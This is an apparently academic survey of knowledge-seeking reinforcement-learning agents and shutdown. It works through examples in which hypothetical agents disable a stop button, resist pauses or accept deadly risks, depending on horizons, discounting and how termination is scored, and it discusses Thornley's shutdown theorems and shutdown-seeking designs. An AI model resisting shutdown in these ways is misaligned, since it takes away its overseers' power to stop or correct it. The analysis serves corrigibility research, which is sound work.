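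An agent with a fixed threshold for exploring eventually stops exploring for good. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) study an agent with N hypotheses that explores only if the predictions of a hypothesis it still considers plausible differ from those of the mixture of hypotheses by more than a threshold h. They measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Each phase of exploration adds at least h² to the score of some hypothesis, and the agent discards a hypothesis once its score exceeds ln(N/δ²), where δ is the accepted risk of discarding the true one. So there can be at most (N/h²) · ln(N/δ²) phases, or about 8,300 with ten hypotheses, a threshold of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk. The agent may still be unsure which hypothesis is true when it stops exploring, but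 the remaining differences are too small to matter for reward.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length. It takes the next action of each with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap, rather than applying a threshold. Otherwise it pursues reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a finite-entropy prior, Inq's total probability of exploring goes to zero with probability 1, because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. For one-step expeditions, the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities in the true environment is at most a constant times Ent(w)/w(μ), the same ratio as before.

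An agent can keep exploring forever even as its probability of exploring goes to zero. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often, even though the squares of those probabilities add up to only about 1.64. Inq's design depends on this, because Inq has to keep checking for mistakes without letting the checks reduce its reward forever. Inq still has reward to collect as its curiosity fades, so it doesn't become indifferent to termination.

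### Real and apparent exhaustion

An agent can have learned everything available to it and still predict badly, as when it knows a noisy coin's bias but can't reliably predict each flip. Accurate prediction doesn't prove knowledge either, because when the lever is jammed, the agent predicts every blank correctly but knows nothing about the coin.

An agent can have uncertainty that no experiment would resolve. Suppose the inside of the coin machine is either red or blue, and no available action reveals which. The agent now has four hypotheses and 2 bits of uncertainty, but it can gain only 1 bit. The tighter limit is found by merging the hypotheses that make the same predictions under every policy, adding their weights, and taking the entropy of the result. As with the jammed lever, the agent will accept termination with 1 bit of uncertainty left. *Statistical learning does not always entail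 knowledge* (2025) finds a related limit for a Bayesian agent that has to judge whether a single proposition is true. If the data describe too few of the features that bear on the proposition, full learning is sometimes impossible and full knowledge is always impossible.

Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. So in the long run, it should be unsure only about differences it can't test, including any it can no longer test because of an irreversible choice it made.

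In all these cases the agent is right that it has nothing to gain. It can also be wrong, most simply because its hypothesis class leaves out the truth. Suppose the coin lands heads seven times in ten, while the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.1. The lead of heads over tails grows by 0.4 per flip on average. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of 0.9 are more than 10^38 to 1, and the agent would give up practically nothing to keep running, even though it will never discover the coin's actual bias. Someone who considered other biases would notice that 70 heads is far too few for a 0.9 coin, but the agent has no hypothesis that fits the flips better.

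If the coin is fair, the lead wanders up and down at random. With c = 0.02, the agent stops after nine flips on average, about 99.9 per cent sure of a false hypothesis. With c = 0, the lead returns to zero infinitely often, and each time the agent is back to 1 bit of uncertainty and expects to learn 0.53 bits from the next flip. A class that is too narrow can therefore make the agent seem to learn for ever, as well as make it wrongly conclude that nothing is left to learn. The bound on what the agent expects to learn still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on the true environment, but the bound in the true environment doesn't apply, because w(μ) is zero.

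Even if the true hypothesis is in its class, an agent may stop before finding it if it starts out confident of another one. Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.9, but the agent gives this a weight of one in a million and is otherwise certain of 0.1. It expects to learn only about 0.00002 bits in total, so any larger cost per flip would make it stop at once. Yet about nine flips would typically change its mind, and by the time it was sure of the truth, its beliefs would have moved by 20 bits. This is why the bound in the true environment divides by the truth's prior weight. Here Ent(w)/w(μ) is about 21 bits, a million times what the agent expects.

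The agent can't detect either mistake by calculating the value of continuing, because that calculation uses only its own hypotheses and their weights. A broader class of hypotheses makes the first mistake less likely. Cohen and colleagues' prior includes every computable environment and still has finite entropy, so it leaves out the truth only if the truth is uncomputable. But this prior makes the second mistake more likely, because it keeps its entropy finite by shifting weight from complex environments to simple ones. An agent in a complex world therefore starts out even more confident that its world is simple.

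## How do horizons and discounting change the choice?

In most of the examples so far, the agent has counted everything it would ever learn and valued a bit of information in the distant future as much as one now. Many published definitions instead give the agent a horizon, or a discount that shrinks the value of later learning. Either one changes how much the agent will give up to avoid termination, and a horizon can also make it accept termination while it still has plenty to learn.

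Suppose an agent has ten sealed boxes and can open one per step. Each box holds a ball that the agent thinks is about 97 per cent likely to be white and otherwise black, so opening a box is worth about 0.2 bits and all ten are worth 2 bits. The boxes stay available until the agent opens them. A stop button will terminate the agent just before step 5, when it has had time to open four boxes. The agent can disable the button, but this takes a whole step, in which it learns nothing. (Like the coin machine, the boxes appear in none of the papers discussed here.)

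### Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

Leike and Hutter count the information the agent receives up to and including step m, and they let m depend on the current step. Their definition therefore covers both an agent with a fixed lifetime, for which m is constant, and an agent with a moving horizon, for which m is always the same number of steps ahead.

An agent whose fixed lifetime ends with step 8 opens four boxes if it leaves the button alone and seven if it spends step 1 disabling it, so it disables the button. After step 8, it accepts termination even though three boxes are still closed, because opening them no longer counts. If its lifetime ended with step 4 instead, it would accept termination from the start, because disabling the button would mean opening one fewer box by step 4, and later boxes wouldn't count.

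An agent with a moving horizon of four steps counts the current step and the next three. At step 1 it counts steps 1 to 4, which all come before the stop, so it leaves the button alone. It would also agree to end just before step 5 without getting anything in return. At step 4 it counts steps 4 to 7. Leaving the button alone now means opening one more box, while disabling it means opening three, so the agent disables it. Its choice changes only because its horizon has moved, since it has learned nothing new about the button.

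An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes indifferent to termination at the end of that lifetime, but this agent never reaches that point because its horizon always ends three steps ahead. It will always accept termination scheduled beyond that horizon, and it will accept immediate termination only if it has nothing to learn in the current step or the three after it.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which a moving horizon stops an agent from ever collecting a reward. The agent can collect the reward once, at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. With a horizon of two steps, the agent always prefers to wait one more step. The same happens to a knowledge-seeker if the reward is information, say from a sensor that works only once but becomes more accurate as it warms up. At every step the agent plans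 to use the sensor at the next one. It would therefore accept a loss at every step to prevent termination, even though it never makes the measurement it is protecting.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, a 2015 paper on people whose impatience falls as the delay grows, describes a similar case. A smoker can go through the hardship of quitting or carry on and die painfully. The smoker always plans to quit later and so never quits.

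An agent that knows its preferences will shift can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one per step, and look for a policy that no single player would want to depart from alone. Such a policy always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. For the growing reward with a horizon of two, one such policy collects at the first opportunity and another at the second.

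They also note that such an agent may gain by making a sacrifice to commit itself in advance. In the box example, the four-step agent can foresee at step 1 that it will later waste a step on disabling the button, which would leave it with three boxes by the end of step 4 instead of four. It would give up to 0.2 bits to lock the button in working order. It would do this to stop its later self from spending a step on something that it doesn't yet count, not because it sees value in termination itself.

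### The condition for time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a gain at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for every t ≥ k

For an agent to stick to its plans, the ratio between the weights of any two future steps must stay the same over time. The weights can all shrink or grow together, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. If a ratio does change, one can build an environment that makes the agent change its mind by offering a choice between gains of suitable sizes at those two steps.

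A fixed lifetime passes the test because the weights are 1 up to the last counted step and 0 afterwards, whatever the current step is. The four-step moving horizon fails because at step 1 it gives step 4 a weight of 1 and step 5 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1.

Geometric discounting is also time-consistent. At step k, it gives a gain at a later step t the weight γ^(t−k), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Moving one step forward divides every remaining weight by γ, so their ratios stay the same. If the weights may depend only on the length of the delay, no other kind of discounting is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter trace this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

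Small departures from the condition cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the total amount by which the weights change from step to step, so an agent that discounts geometrically and ignores everything beyond a distant cut-off behaves almost consistently. With γ = 0.9 and a cut-off at 50 steps, the ignored weights make up about half a per cent of the total. The four-step agent behaves inconsistently because its weights drop from 1 to 0 at a nearby horizon.

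Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has a more unusual horizon, which puts a weight of 1 on the step exactly m steps ahead and 0 on every other step. The agent's score at that step reflects everything it has learned so far. This horizon fails the test because the step that counts changes as the agent advances. With m = 3, and if termination freezes what the agent knows, it treats the stop button as the four-step agent does. At step 1, its score depends only on how many boxes it will have opened by the end of step 4. By step 4, what counts is the total at the end of step 7, which it can't reach without disabling the button.

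Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, prediction-seeker and survival agent also have moving horizons, so at any given moment even the survival agent has no reason to oppose a change to its code that would happen beyond its horizon. Only their goal-seeker, whose weights halve with each step, is time-consistent.

### Adding up what the agent learns

For information gain, counting only what the agent knows at one step gives the same value as adding up the gains from every step, as long as there is no discounting.

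Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove this with the chain rule. Suppose a hypothesis has weight w₀ at the start, w₁ after one percept and w₂ after another. Then

log₂(w₂/w₀) = log₂(w₂/w₁) + log₂(w₁/w₀)

Averaging the left side over the hypotheses, using their final weights w₂, gives the total information gain, and averaging log₂(w₂/w₁) the same way gives the gain from the later percept. The gain from the earlier percept is the average of the remaining term, log₂(w₁/w₀), with weights w₁, but here the weights are w₂. The two averages are equal in expectation because a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in any particular direction, so w₂ averaged over the possible later percepts equals w₁. The expected total is therefore the gain from the earlier percept plus the expected gain from the later one.

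The rule holds only for expected gains. If the bent coin lands heads and then tails, the two flips yield 0.53 and 0.74 bits, but the agent ends with its original beliefs, so its total gain measured from the start is zero. Averaged over both possible results of the second flip, the total is 0.74 bits, which equals the sum of the expected gains worked out earlier.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, maximising what it will learn from now on is the same as maximising what it will know at the end, since what it has already learned is a constant. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, state more generally that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the expected sum of undiscounted gains equals the expected change in the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, regardless of how the agent reaches those beliefs.

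This isn't true of every way of rewarding learning. Viteri and colleagues compare a plan that reveals four independent bits at once with one that reveals three of them in turn and never reveals the fourth. An information-seeker prefers the first plan. An agent that scores each update by the total absolute change in its probabilities prefers the second, because each halving of the possibilities scores 1, for a total of 3, while learning all four bits at once scores only 1.875. If termination followed as soon as either plan was complete, the information-seeker would learn all four bits and have nothing left to learn when it was terminated. The other agent would choose the plan that takes longer and reveals less.

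When later gains are discounted, their sum no longer equals the total information the agent has gained by the end. With γ = 0.9, two flips of the coin are worth 0.53 + 0.9 × 0.21 ≈ 0.72 bits, while seeing both results at once would be worth 0.74. The agent ends up with the same beliefs either way, but it values them more if they come sooner.

Sometimes this impatience is useful. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can ask whether it will ever ring, or just listen. The agent gives "never" a probability of one half, and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty. Without discounting or a horizon, every policy is worth 2 bits, because listening forever removes all the uncertainty in the limit. The agent is therefore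 indifferent between asking now and never asking, but with any discount factor below 1, it asks.

The choice affects how much the agent will later give up to survive. If it asks and the answer is "never", it has nothing left to learn and accepts termination at once. If it doesn't ask and the alarm never rings, some doubt remains however long the silence has lasted. After ten silent chances to ring, about 0.013 bits of doubt remain, so the agent still resists termination slightly.

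### Pausing the agent

Some of these agents would lose as much from a pause as from termination. Suppose an operator pauses the agent for four steps, starting at step 1, and leaves the boxes as they were. The paused steps still count towards the agent's lifetime, horizon or discount. The table shows what the agent would lose from this pause and from immediate termination, with no stop button in place.

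| What the agent counts | Loss from a four-step pause (bits) | Loss from termination (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, without discounting | 0 | 2.0 |
| A fixed lifetime of 12 steps | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A moving horizon of 4 steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything, with γ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.30 |

The undiscounted agent accepts a pause of any length, since the boxes will still be there afterwards. The agent with a fixed lifetime loses only the two boxes it no longer has time to open. For a geometric discounter, a pause of n steps removes a share 1 − γⁿ of its remaining value, so a long enough pause is almost as bad as termination. For the moving-horizon agent, a pause that covers its whole horizon is exactly as bad as termination, and the agent will give up just as much to prevent it.

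If the pause also stops the step count, so that step 1 happens later, none of these agents loses anything. One way to get a discounting agent to accept pauses is therefore to count its steps by its own percepts rather than by an outside clock.

### When a discounting agent disables the stop button

Suppose now that the agent discounts geometrically and that step 1 is its only chance to disable the button. If it leaves the button alone, it opens boxes at steps 1 to 4, which is worth

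0.2 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)

If it disables the button, it opens all ten boxes at steps 2 to 11, which is worth

0.2 × (γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰)

Cancelling the terms that appear in both shows that disabling is better when γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … + γ¹⁰ is greater than 1. This holds if γ is above about 0.74. (If each box were available only at its own step, so that the agent lost a box by using step 1, the threshold would be almost the same, at 0.745.)

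As the table shows, discounting reduces the value of the boxes beyond the stop and increases the loss from delaying all the boxes by one step.

| γ | Value of surviving past step 4 (bits) | Cost of using step 1 (bits) | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | No |

The agent with γ = 0.5 leaves the button alone, but surviving is still worth 0.02 bits to it. It would disable the button if doing so meant giving up less than that. In general, discounting multiplies the expected gains by positive weights, so it can't turn any of them negative. It lowers how much information the agent will give up to survive, but it doesn't make termination attractive unless the ending is itself informative.

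Discounting can also make the value of survival finite. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The expected information from T flips grows in proportion to log T, without limit, so an undiscounted agent with unlimited time would put an infinite value on continuing. With discounting, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ) bits, or 10 bits for γ = 0.9, because one flip can't yield more than 1 bit. But a discounted sum can still be infinite if the amount the agent can learn from one observation grows fast enough. Sun and colleagues show this with an endless series of increasingly informative slot machines.

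Sun and colleagues, like Lattimore and Hutter, mention that γ can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. An undiscounted agent that faces a 10 per cent chance of termination after every step values the ten boxes at 1.30 bits, the same as an agent that faces no danger but discounts with γ = 0.9. But the first agent would give up as much as 0.70 bits to remove the threat, since without it the boxes are worth the full 2 bits, while the second has no threat to remove. If a designer uses γ to represent a real risk of termination, the agent therefore can't try to reduce that risk, because it appears only as a fixed number in the agent's value function.

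### Thornley's theorems on patience and shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves results of this kind for a much wider class of agents. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest this is hard, whatever the agent's goals are.

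One result concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about the attempt for its own sake.

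An agent with transitive preferences can rarely lack a preference between a short run and a long one if its preferences are also complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. When such an agent is indifferent, improving either prospect makes it prefer that one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. A short run and a long run could each yield from zero to five facts, which makes 36 possible pairs, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. An undiscounted knowledge-seeker that scores termination at zero is indifferent in exactly six if the facts are equally informative, because it is indifferent whenever both runs yield the same number of facts.

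The theorem closest to the stop-button example concerns patience. Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would give up some utility at an earlier step for a larger amount later, and would refuse a trade in the opposite direction. If such an agent also meets his other conditions, it will in some cases sacrifice utility early either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. More patient agents will sacrifice more. His fact-discovering agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, so it will forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step 2. A geometric discounter that values each fact equally makes this trade if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495.

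The boxes fit this pattern, but Thornley's assumptions differ from those of the knowledge-seeking theory. He doesn't say how the agent scores shutdown, so his theorem allows for agents that would give something up to cause it. An information-seeker that scores termination at zero would never do this, because it never expects to lose by continuing. Only the half of the theorem about preventing shutdown applies to this agent.

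Thornley's theorem also concerns what the agent would choose if certain sequences of gains were available, and doesn't guarantee that they ever are. A patient agent that has opened all ten boxes would still prefer a large gain later to a small one now, but no gains remain, so it accepts termination. Thornley also gives the agent a single ranking of whole histories, so his result applies to a moving-horizon agent only at one moment at a time. It doesn't describe an agent that agrees to a shutdown at step 1 and resists it at step 4.

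Thornley considers making agents impatient a promising remedy, but points out that an agent has to be patient to be useful, and that the remedy works only if interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. In the box example, whether this condition holds depends on when the agent can interfere. An agent with γ = 0.6 won't give up step 1 to disable the button. But if it can still disable the button at step 4, the boxes it would lose are only a step or so away, and it will do so for any γ above about 0.50. A discounting agent that can choose when to interfere will wait until step 4 anyway, because it loses less value from a delay that comes later. Impatience therefore prevents interference only if the agent has to act well before the button takes effect.

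## How does the value assigned to termination change the answer?

Horizons and discounting change how much an agent will give up to survive, but nearly all the examples so far have given termination itself a score of zero. Zero is the obvious score for an agent that adds up what it learns, because it learns nothing after it stops. For an agent that collects rewards or measures its knowledge on a different scale, zero can be the worst or the best score available.

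### Moving every reward up or down

For reward-maximisers, Martin and colleagues proved in Theorem 5, described earlier, that a missing percept is worth the same as a death state with a reward of zero. No designer sets this zero, so it stays fixed when a designer raises or lowers all the other rewards.

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that already knows its environment and has an action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. That action has a value of zero. If no reward is ever negative, as when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids the action because another is worth more (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, as when they lie between −1 and 0, the agent takes it because every alternative is worth less (Theorem 8). Martin and colleagues suggest that the range of rewards in a sense sets the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself.

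Adding the same number to every reward normally has no effect on behaviour, but Leike notes that this is only guaranteed if the percept probabilities add up to 1. For each step, adding c to every reward raises a policy's value by c times the discount times the probability that the interaction lasts that long. If a percept is certain to arrive at every step, the increase is the same for all policies, so the choice between them is unaffected. If the interaction might end, the increase is larger for policies under which the agent survives longer. Adding a positive constant therefore makes surviving more valuable relative to terminating, and subtracting one makes it less valuable.

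Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that makes this easy to see. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights for successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth

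2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. Now subtract 0.75 from both rewards, which leaves 0.25 and 1.25. The safe policy is worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42, so the agent takes a 50 per cent risk of termination at every step. The choice reverses as soon as the designer subtracts more than 1/2. (Wyeth and Hutter give only the values 1 and 2/3.)

Both rewards are still positive after this change, so positive rewards don't make an agent avoid every risk of termination. Theorem 7 rules out only actions that are certain to end the interaction. It also assumes that at least one available action has a value other than zero. Martin and colleagues leave out cases where every available action has a value of zero because they involve no interesting decision, but these include the case where a knowledge-seeker has nothing left to learn and accepts termination.

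An older definition of value, from *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), penalises termination more heavily. It adds up rewards only over histories that reach a given step, then takes the limit as that step goes to infinity. If a history ends, every reward the agent received in it drops out of the sum. The risky policy in the perilous environment is then worth 0 instead of 2/3, because the agent has no chance of surviving for ever. Such an agent would prefer any tiny reward that it could survive to a reward of 1 followed by certain termination.

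The formula for V_I has the same feature when the horizon is more than one step away, because it sums over whole strings of percepts up to the horizon. Suppose the coin machine works for one step and then ends, whatever the agent does. With a horizon of one step, flipping the bent coin is worth 0.53 bits. With a horizon of two steps, no string reaches the horizon, so flipping is worth nothing and the agent is indifferent between flipping and waiting. If the gains from each step are added up instead, as in the earlier examples, flipping is again worth 0.53 bits. A designer therefore has to decide both what termination is worth and whether the agent keeps credit for what it learned before termination.

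### A knowledge-seeker with a negative scale

Ring and Orseau measure knowledge by how many environments the agent has ruled out. In their model every environment is a deterministic program, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that are consistent with the history h. The agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

and it counts this utility only at the step that lies m steps ahead. As the agent learns, ρ(h) shrinks and the utility rises towards zero. It never gets there, because the true environment always remains consistent with the history.

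Under Martin and colleagues' account of termination, an agent with this utility, −ρ(h), will always prefer to end. If the interaction stops before the step at which utility is counted, the agent scores zero, which is better than anything it could achieve by learning, because −ρ(h) is negative. Neither paper draws this conclusion, and it reveals little about the desire for knowledge, because adding 1 to the utility reverses the preference. The new utility, 1 − ρ(h), is the prior weight of the environments that the agent has ruled out. It arguably fits Ring and Orseau's framework better than the original, since they define utilities as numbers between 0 and 1.

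Adding 1 doesn't produce a well-behaved knowledge-seeker either. With the coin that has either two heads or two tails, each given a weight of 1/2, the agent has nothing left to learn after one flip. The table shows the agent's score at the step that matters under three ways of scoring a history that has already ended.

| What has happened by the step that counts | −ρ(h), termination scores 0 | 1 − ρ(h), termination scores 0 | −ρ(h), termination freezes the score |
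|---|---|---|---|
| It flipped and is still running | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| It only waited and is still running | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| It flipped and then terminated | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| It terminated without flipping | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the first column of scores, the agent prefers termination whether or not it has flipped the coin. With the second, it resists termination even when the flip has left it nothing to learn, because it would lose the credit for what it already knows. It behaves like the information-seeking agent only with the third, resisting termination while the coin is unknown and accepting it afterwards.

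The information-seeking agent's utility is a gain, so an agent that has stopped gets zero. Ring and Orseau's utility is a level, like an account balance. Scoring termination at zero therefore benefits an agent whose level is negative and harms one whose level is positive. If termination instead freezes the level, it can't be better than continuing, because ρ(h) never rises as the history grows longer.

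In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent has no such preference for ending, because the history continues after the environment replaces its program. If a program that only waits replaced the agent's before the flip, the agent would get −1 instead of −1/2, so it tries to prevent the replacement. Adding 1 would raise both values equally and would not change the agent's preference. Every history in the model reaches the step at which value is counted, so there are no missing percepts to be assigned zero.

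### When survival itself counts as a surprise

Entropy-seeking agents have a different difficulty. Their utility is never negative, but it can include surprise at having survived. This is why the entropy-seeker in Leike and Hutter's two-action example prefers the uninformative action β to the informative action α. Let p be the probability that any percept arrives, which is 0.1 for α and 0.5 for β. Without rescaling, the value of an action splits into two parts:

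p × (uncertainty about which percept arrives) + p × log₂(1/p)

For α, 0.1 bits come from telling the hypotheses apart and 0.332 bits from the agent's surprise at receiving a percept at all, for a total of 0.432. For β, the corresponding figures are 0 and 0.5. Leike and Hutter describe this as confusing knowledge with the entropy that comes from the probability of the sequence ending.

Rescaling the mixture makes α worth 1 bit and β worth 0, so the agent picks α. But the rescaled agent ignores the risk of termination. It would choose α over a perfectly safe action worth 0.9 bits, even if α had only a one-in-a-million chance of returning anything.

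Treating death as a percept includes the risk of dying in the agent's calculation, but it makes the entropy-seeker's mistake worse. Action α then has three possible outcomes, two ordinary percepts with probability 0.05 each and death with probability 0.9, so the entropy-seeker values it at about 0.57 bits. Action β leads to life or death with equal probability, so the entropy-seeker values it at 1 bit. An information-seeking agent still values α at 0.1 bits and β at zero, because the death percept is equally likely under both hypotheses.

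To isolate the effect, consider an action that teaches nothing. The agent knows that it will survive with probability p and knows which percept it will then receive. The table gives the value of this action, in bits, to an agent that looks one step ahead. The last column uses Leike and Hutter's published formula for the information-seeking agent, which rescales the mixture but not the individual hypotheses. (Apart from 0.5 bits for the entropy-seeker at p = 0.5, which is action β, these values come from applying the definitions and appear in none of the papers.)

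| Survival chance p | Entropy-seeker, percept goes missing | Entropy-seeker, death is a percept | Information-seeker, death is a percept | Information-seeker, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.07 |

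The first column of values follows −p log₂ p, which peaks at 0.53 bits when p, the chance of survival, is about 0.37. On its last step, an entropy-seeker of this kind would therefore prefer an action with a 63 per cent chance of killing it to a harmless one with a predictable result. This preference is an artefact of counting the surprise of surviving but not the surprise of dying, when a sensible account of curiosity would include both or neither.

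The last column follows p log₂ p and is also an artefact, caused by the mismatch in scales. The value is zero for certain survival and, in the limit, for certain death, but negative for anything in between. An agent that used these values would sacrifice something to avoid an uncertain fate but would be indifferent between certain survival and certain death. Leike's later thesis avoids the mismatch by assuming that the mixture has no missing probability.

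The values in the second column are the entropy of a biased coin toss, and here the calculation is correct. An entropy-seeking agent wants percepts it can't predict, and its own survival is also unpredictable. The problem is the agent's goal, which also makes it stare at a detuned television.

With a longer horizon, the agent also loses future surprise if it dies, but that isn't always enough to make it cautious. Suppose the entropy-seeker counts death as a percept and expects V bits of surprise from the rest of its life. A risk q of dying now reduces its expected surprise by q × V bits but adds more than q × log₂(1/q) bits. The agent therefore gains from any risk smaller than 2^(−V), however large V is. If V is 5 bits, the optimal risk of death is about 3 per cent, which gives the agent about 0.04 bits more than no risk at all. If death is a missing percept instead, the surprise of dying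 doesn't count, and the agent seeks such risks only if V is less than 1.44 bits.

The information-seeking agent never seeks a known risk for its own sake. The risk has zero value to it and reduces the amount it still expects to learn by a fraction q. The zeros in its column depend on the agent knowing how deadly the action is, since an action of unknown deadliness could teach it something.

### Missing probability as ignorance

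All of this assumes that the missing probability is a chance of termination. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a semimeasure in a similarly literal way, as a random sequence that may be finite or infinite. But Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. When a program in the universal mixture stops printing, the world may have ended, or the program may just be a poor hypothesis that has run out of predictions.

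In the second case, the missing probability measures what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the mixture gives heads and tails a probability of 0.495 each. Under the death reading, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of ending. Under the ignorance reading, a percept will certainly arrive, and the probability of heads lies between 0.495 and 0.505. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and needs a rule for choosing a policy given that set. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule based on the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that also works when probabilities don't add up. The rule assigns each policy its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

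If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings give every policy the same value. The worst outcome after the predictions run out is a reward of zero forever, which has the same value as a death state. The readings give different values in the perilous environment, where the lowest possible reward is 1. If a pessimistic agent takes action 2 and its predictions run out, it expects a reward of at least 1 on every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of the risky policy above 2/3. The exact value works out to 4/3, which is more than the safe policy's 1, so the agent takes action 2 every time.

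Under the ignorance reading, shifting the reward range also doesn't change which policy is better. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, the worst case also falls by 3, and the risky policy is still better by 1/3. An agent with negative rewards has no special reason to seek missing probability, because it expects the worst negative reward there rather than an escape from negative rewards. Theorem 8 depends on the missing probability being actual termination.

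Wyeth and Hutter leave open which reading is right. They see problems with the death reading, but they also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they suggest that a well-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. For an information-seeking agent that adds up its gains, choosing between the death and pessimistic readings often makes no difference. If some possible future teaches it nothing more, the pessimistic value of losing its predictions is zero further bits, the same as the value of stopping.

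Anyone who keeps the death reading can at least state explicitly what value termination receives. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI whose utility function covers both finite and infinite histories. A designer can then choose the utility of a history that ends, such as the total information the agent had gained by that point. Their general framework also covers Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. It mainly requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the utility only very slightly.

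### Giving termination a positive score

Suppose that a designer uses this freedom to give the agent a bonus of B bits for terminating, that the agent can end itself at any step, and that it discounts by γ. Putting off termination by one step then costs it (1 − γ) × B. With γ = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the cost is 0.02 bits, the same as the penalty per flip in the earlier stopping problem, and the agent turns out to follow the same rule. It flips the bent coin until heads or tails leads by three and then ends itself. If B is above about 5.3 bits, it ends itself without flipping at all. If B is negative, it resists termination even when it has nothing left to learn. (None of the papers considers this agent.)

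Without discounting, the agent with a positive bonus has no best moment to stop. It always learns a little from one more flip, and it can still collect the same bonus afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar case, a one-off reward that grows towards 1 the longer the agent waits, to show why they need the utility function to be continuous.

Martin and colleagues suggest a practical use for an agent that prefers termination. Others had proposed tripwires, which shut a system down if it violates a stated condition. Martin and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a condition that a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't get round. They tentatively suggest making the agent's rewards negative instead. The agent would then have a reason to end itself as soon as it was able to, rather than improve itself until it became dangerous, and nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition. They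 admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops a related idea for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from such a system, its designers put barriers between it and shutdown. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the system access once it has completed enough tasks. If the system learns to hack before then, it uses that skill to break the safe's codes and shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson choose the dangerous ability in advance and design the barrier so that this ability defeats it, whereas Martin and colleagues want to avoid naming a condition.

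They argue that shutdown is an unusually safe goal because the system can't keep working on it after succeeding. A system that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting and making more. But a system can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it must be running to believe anything.

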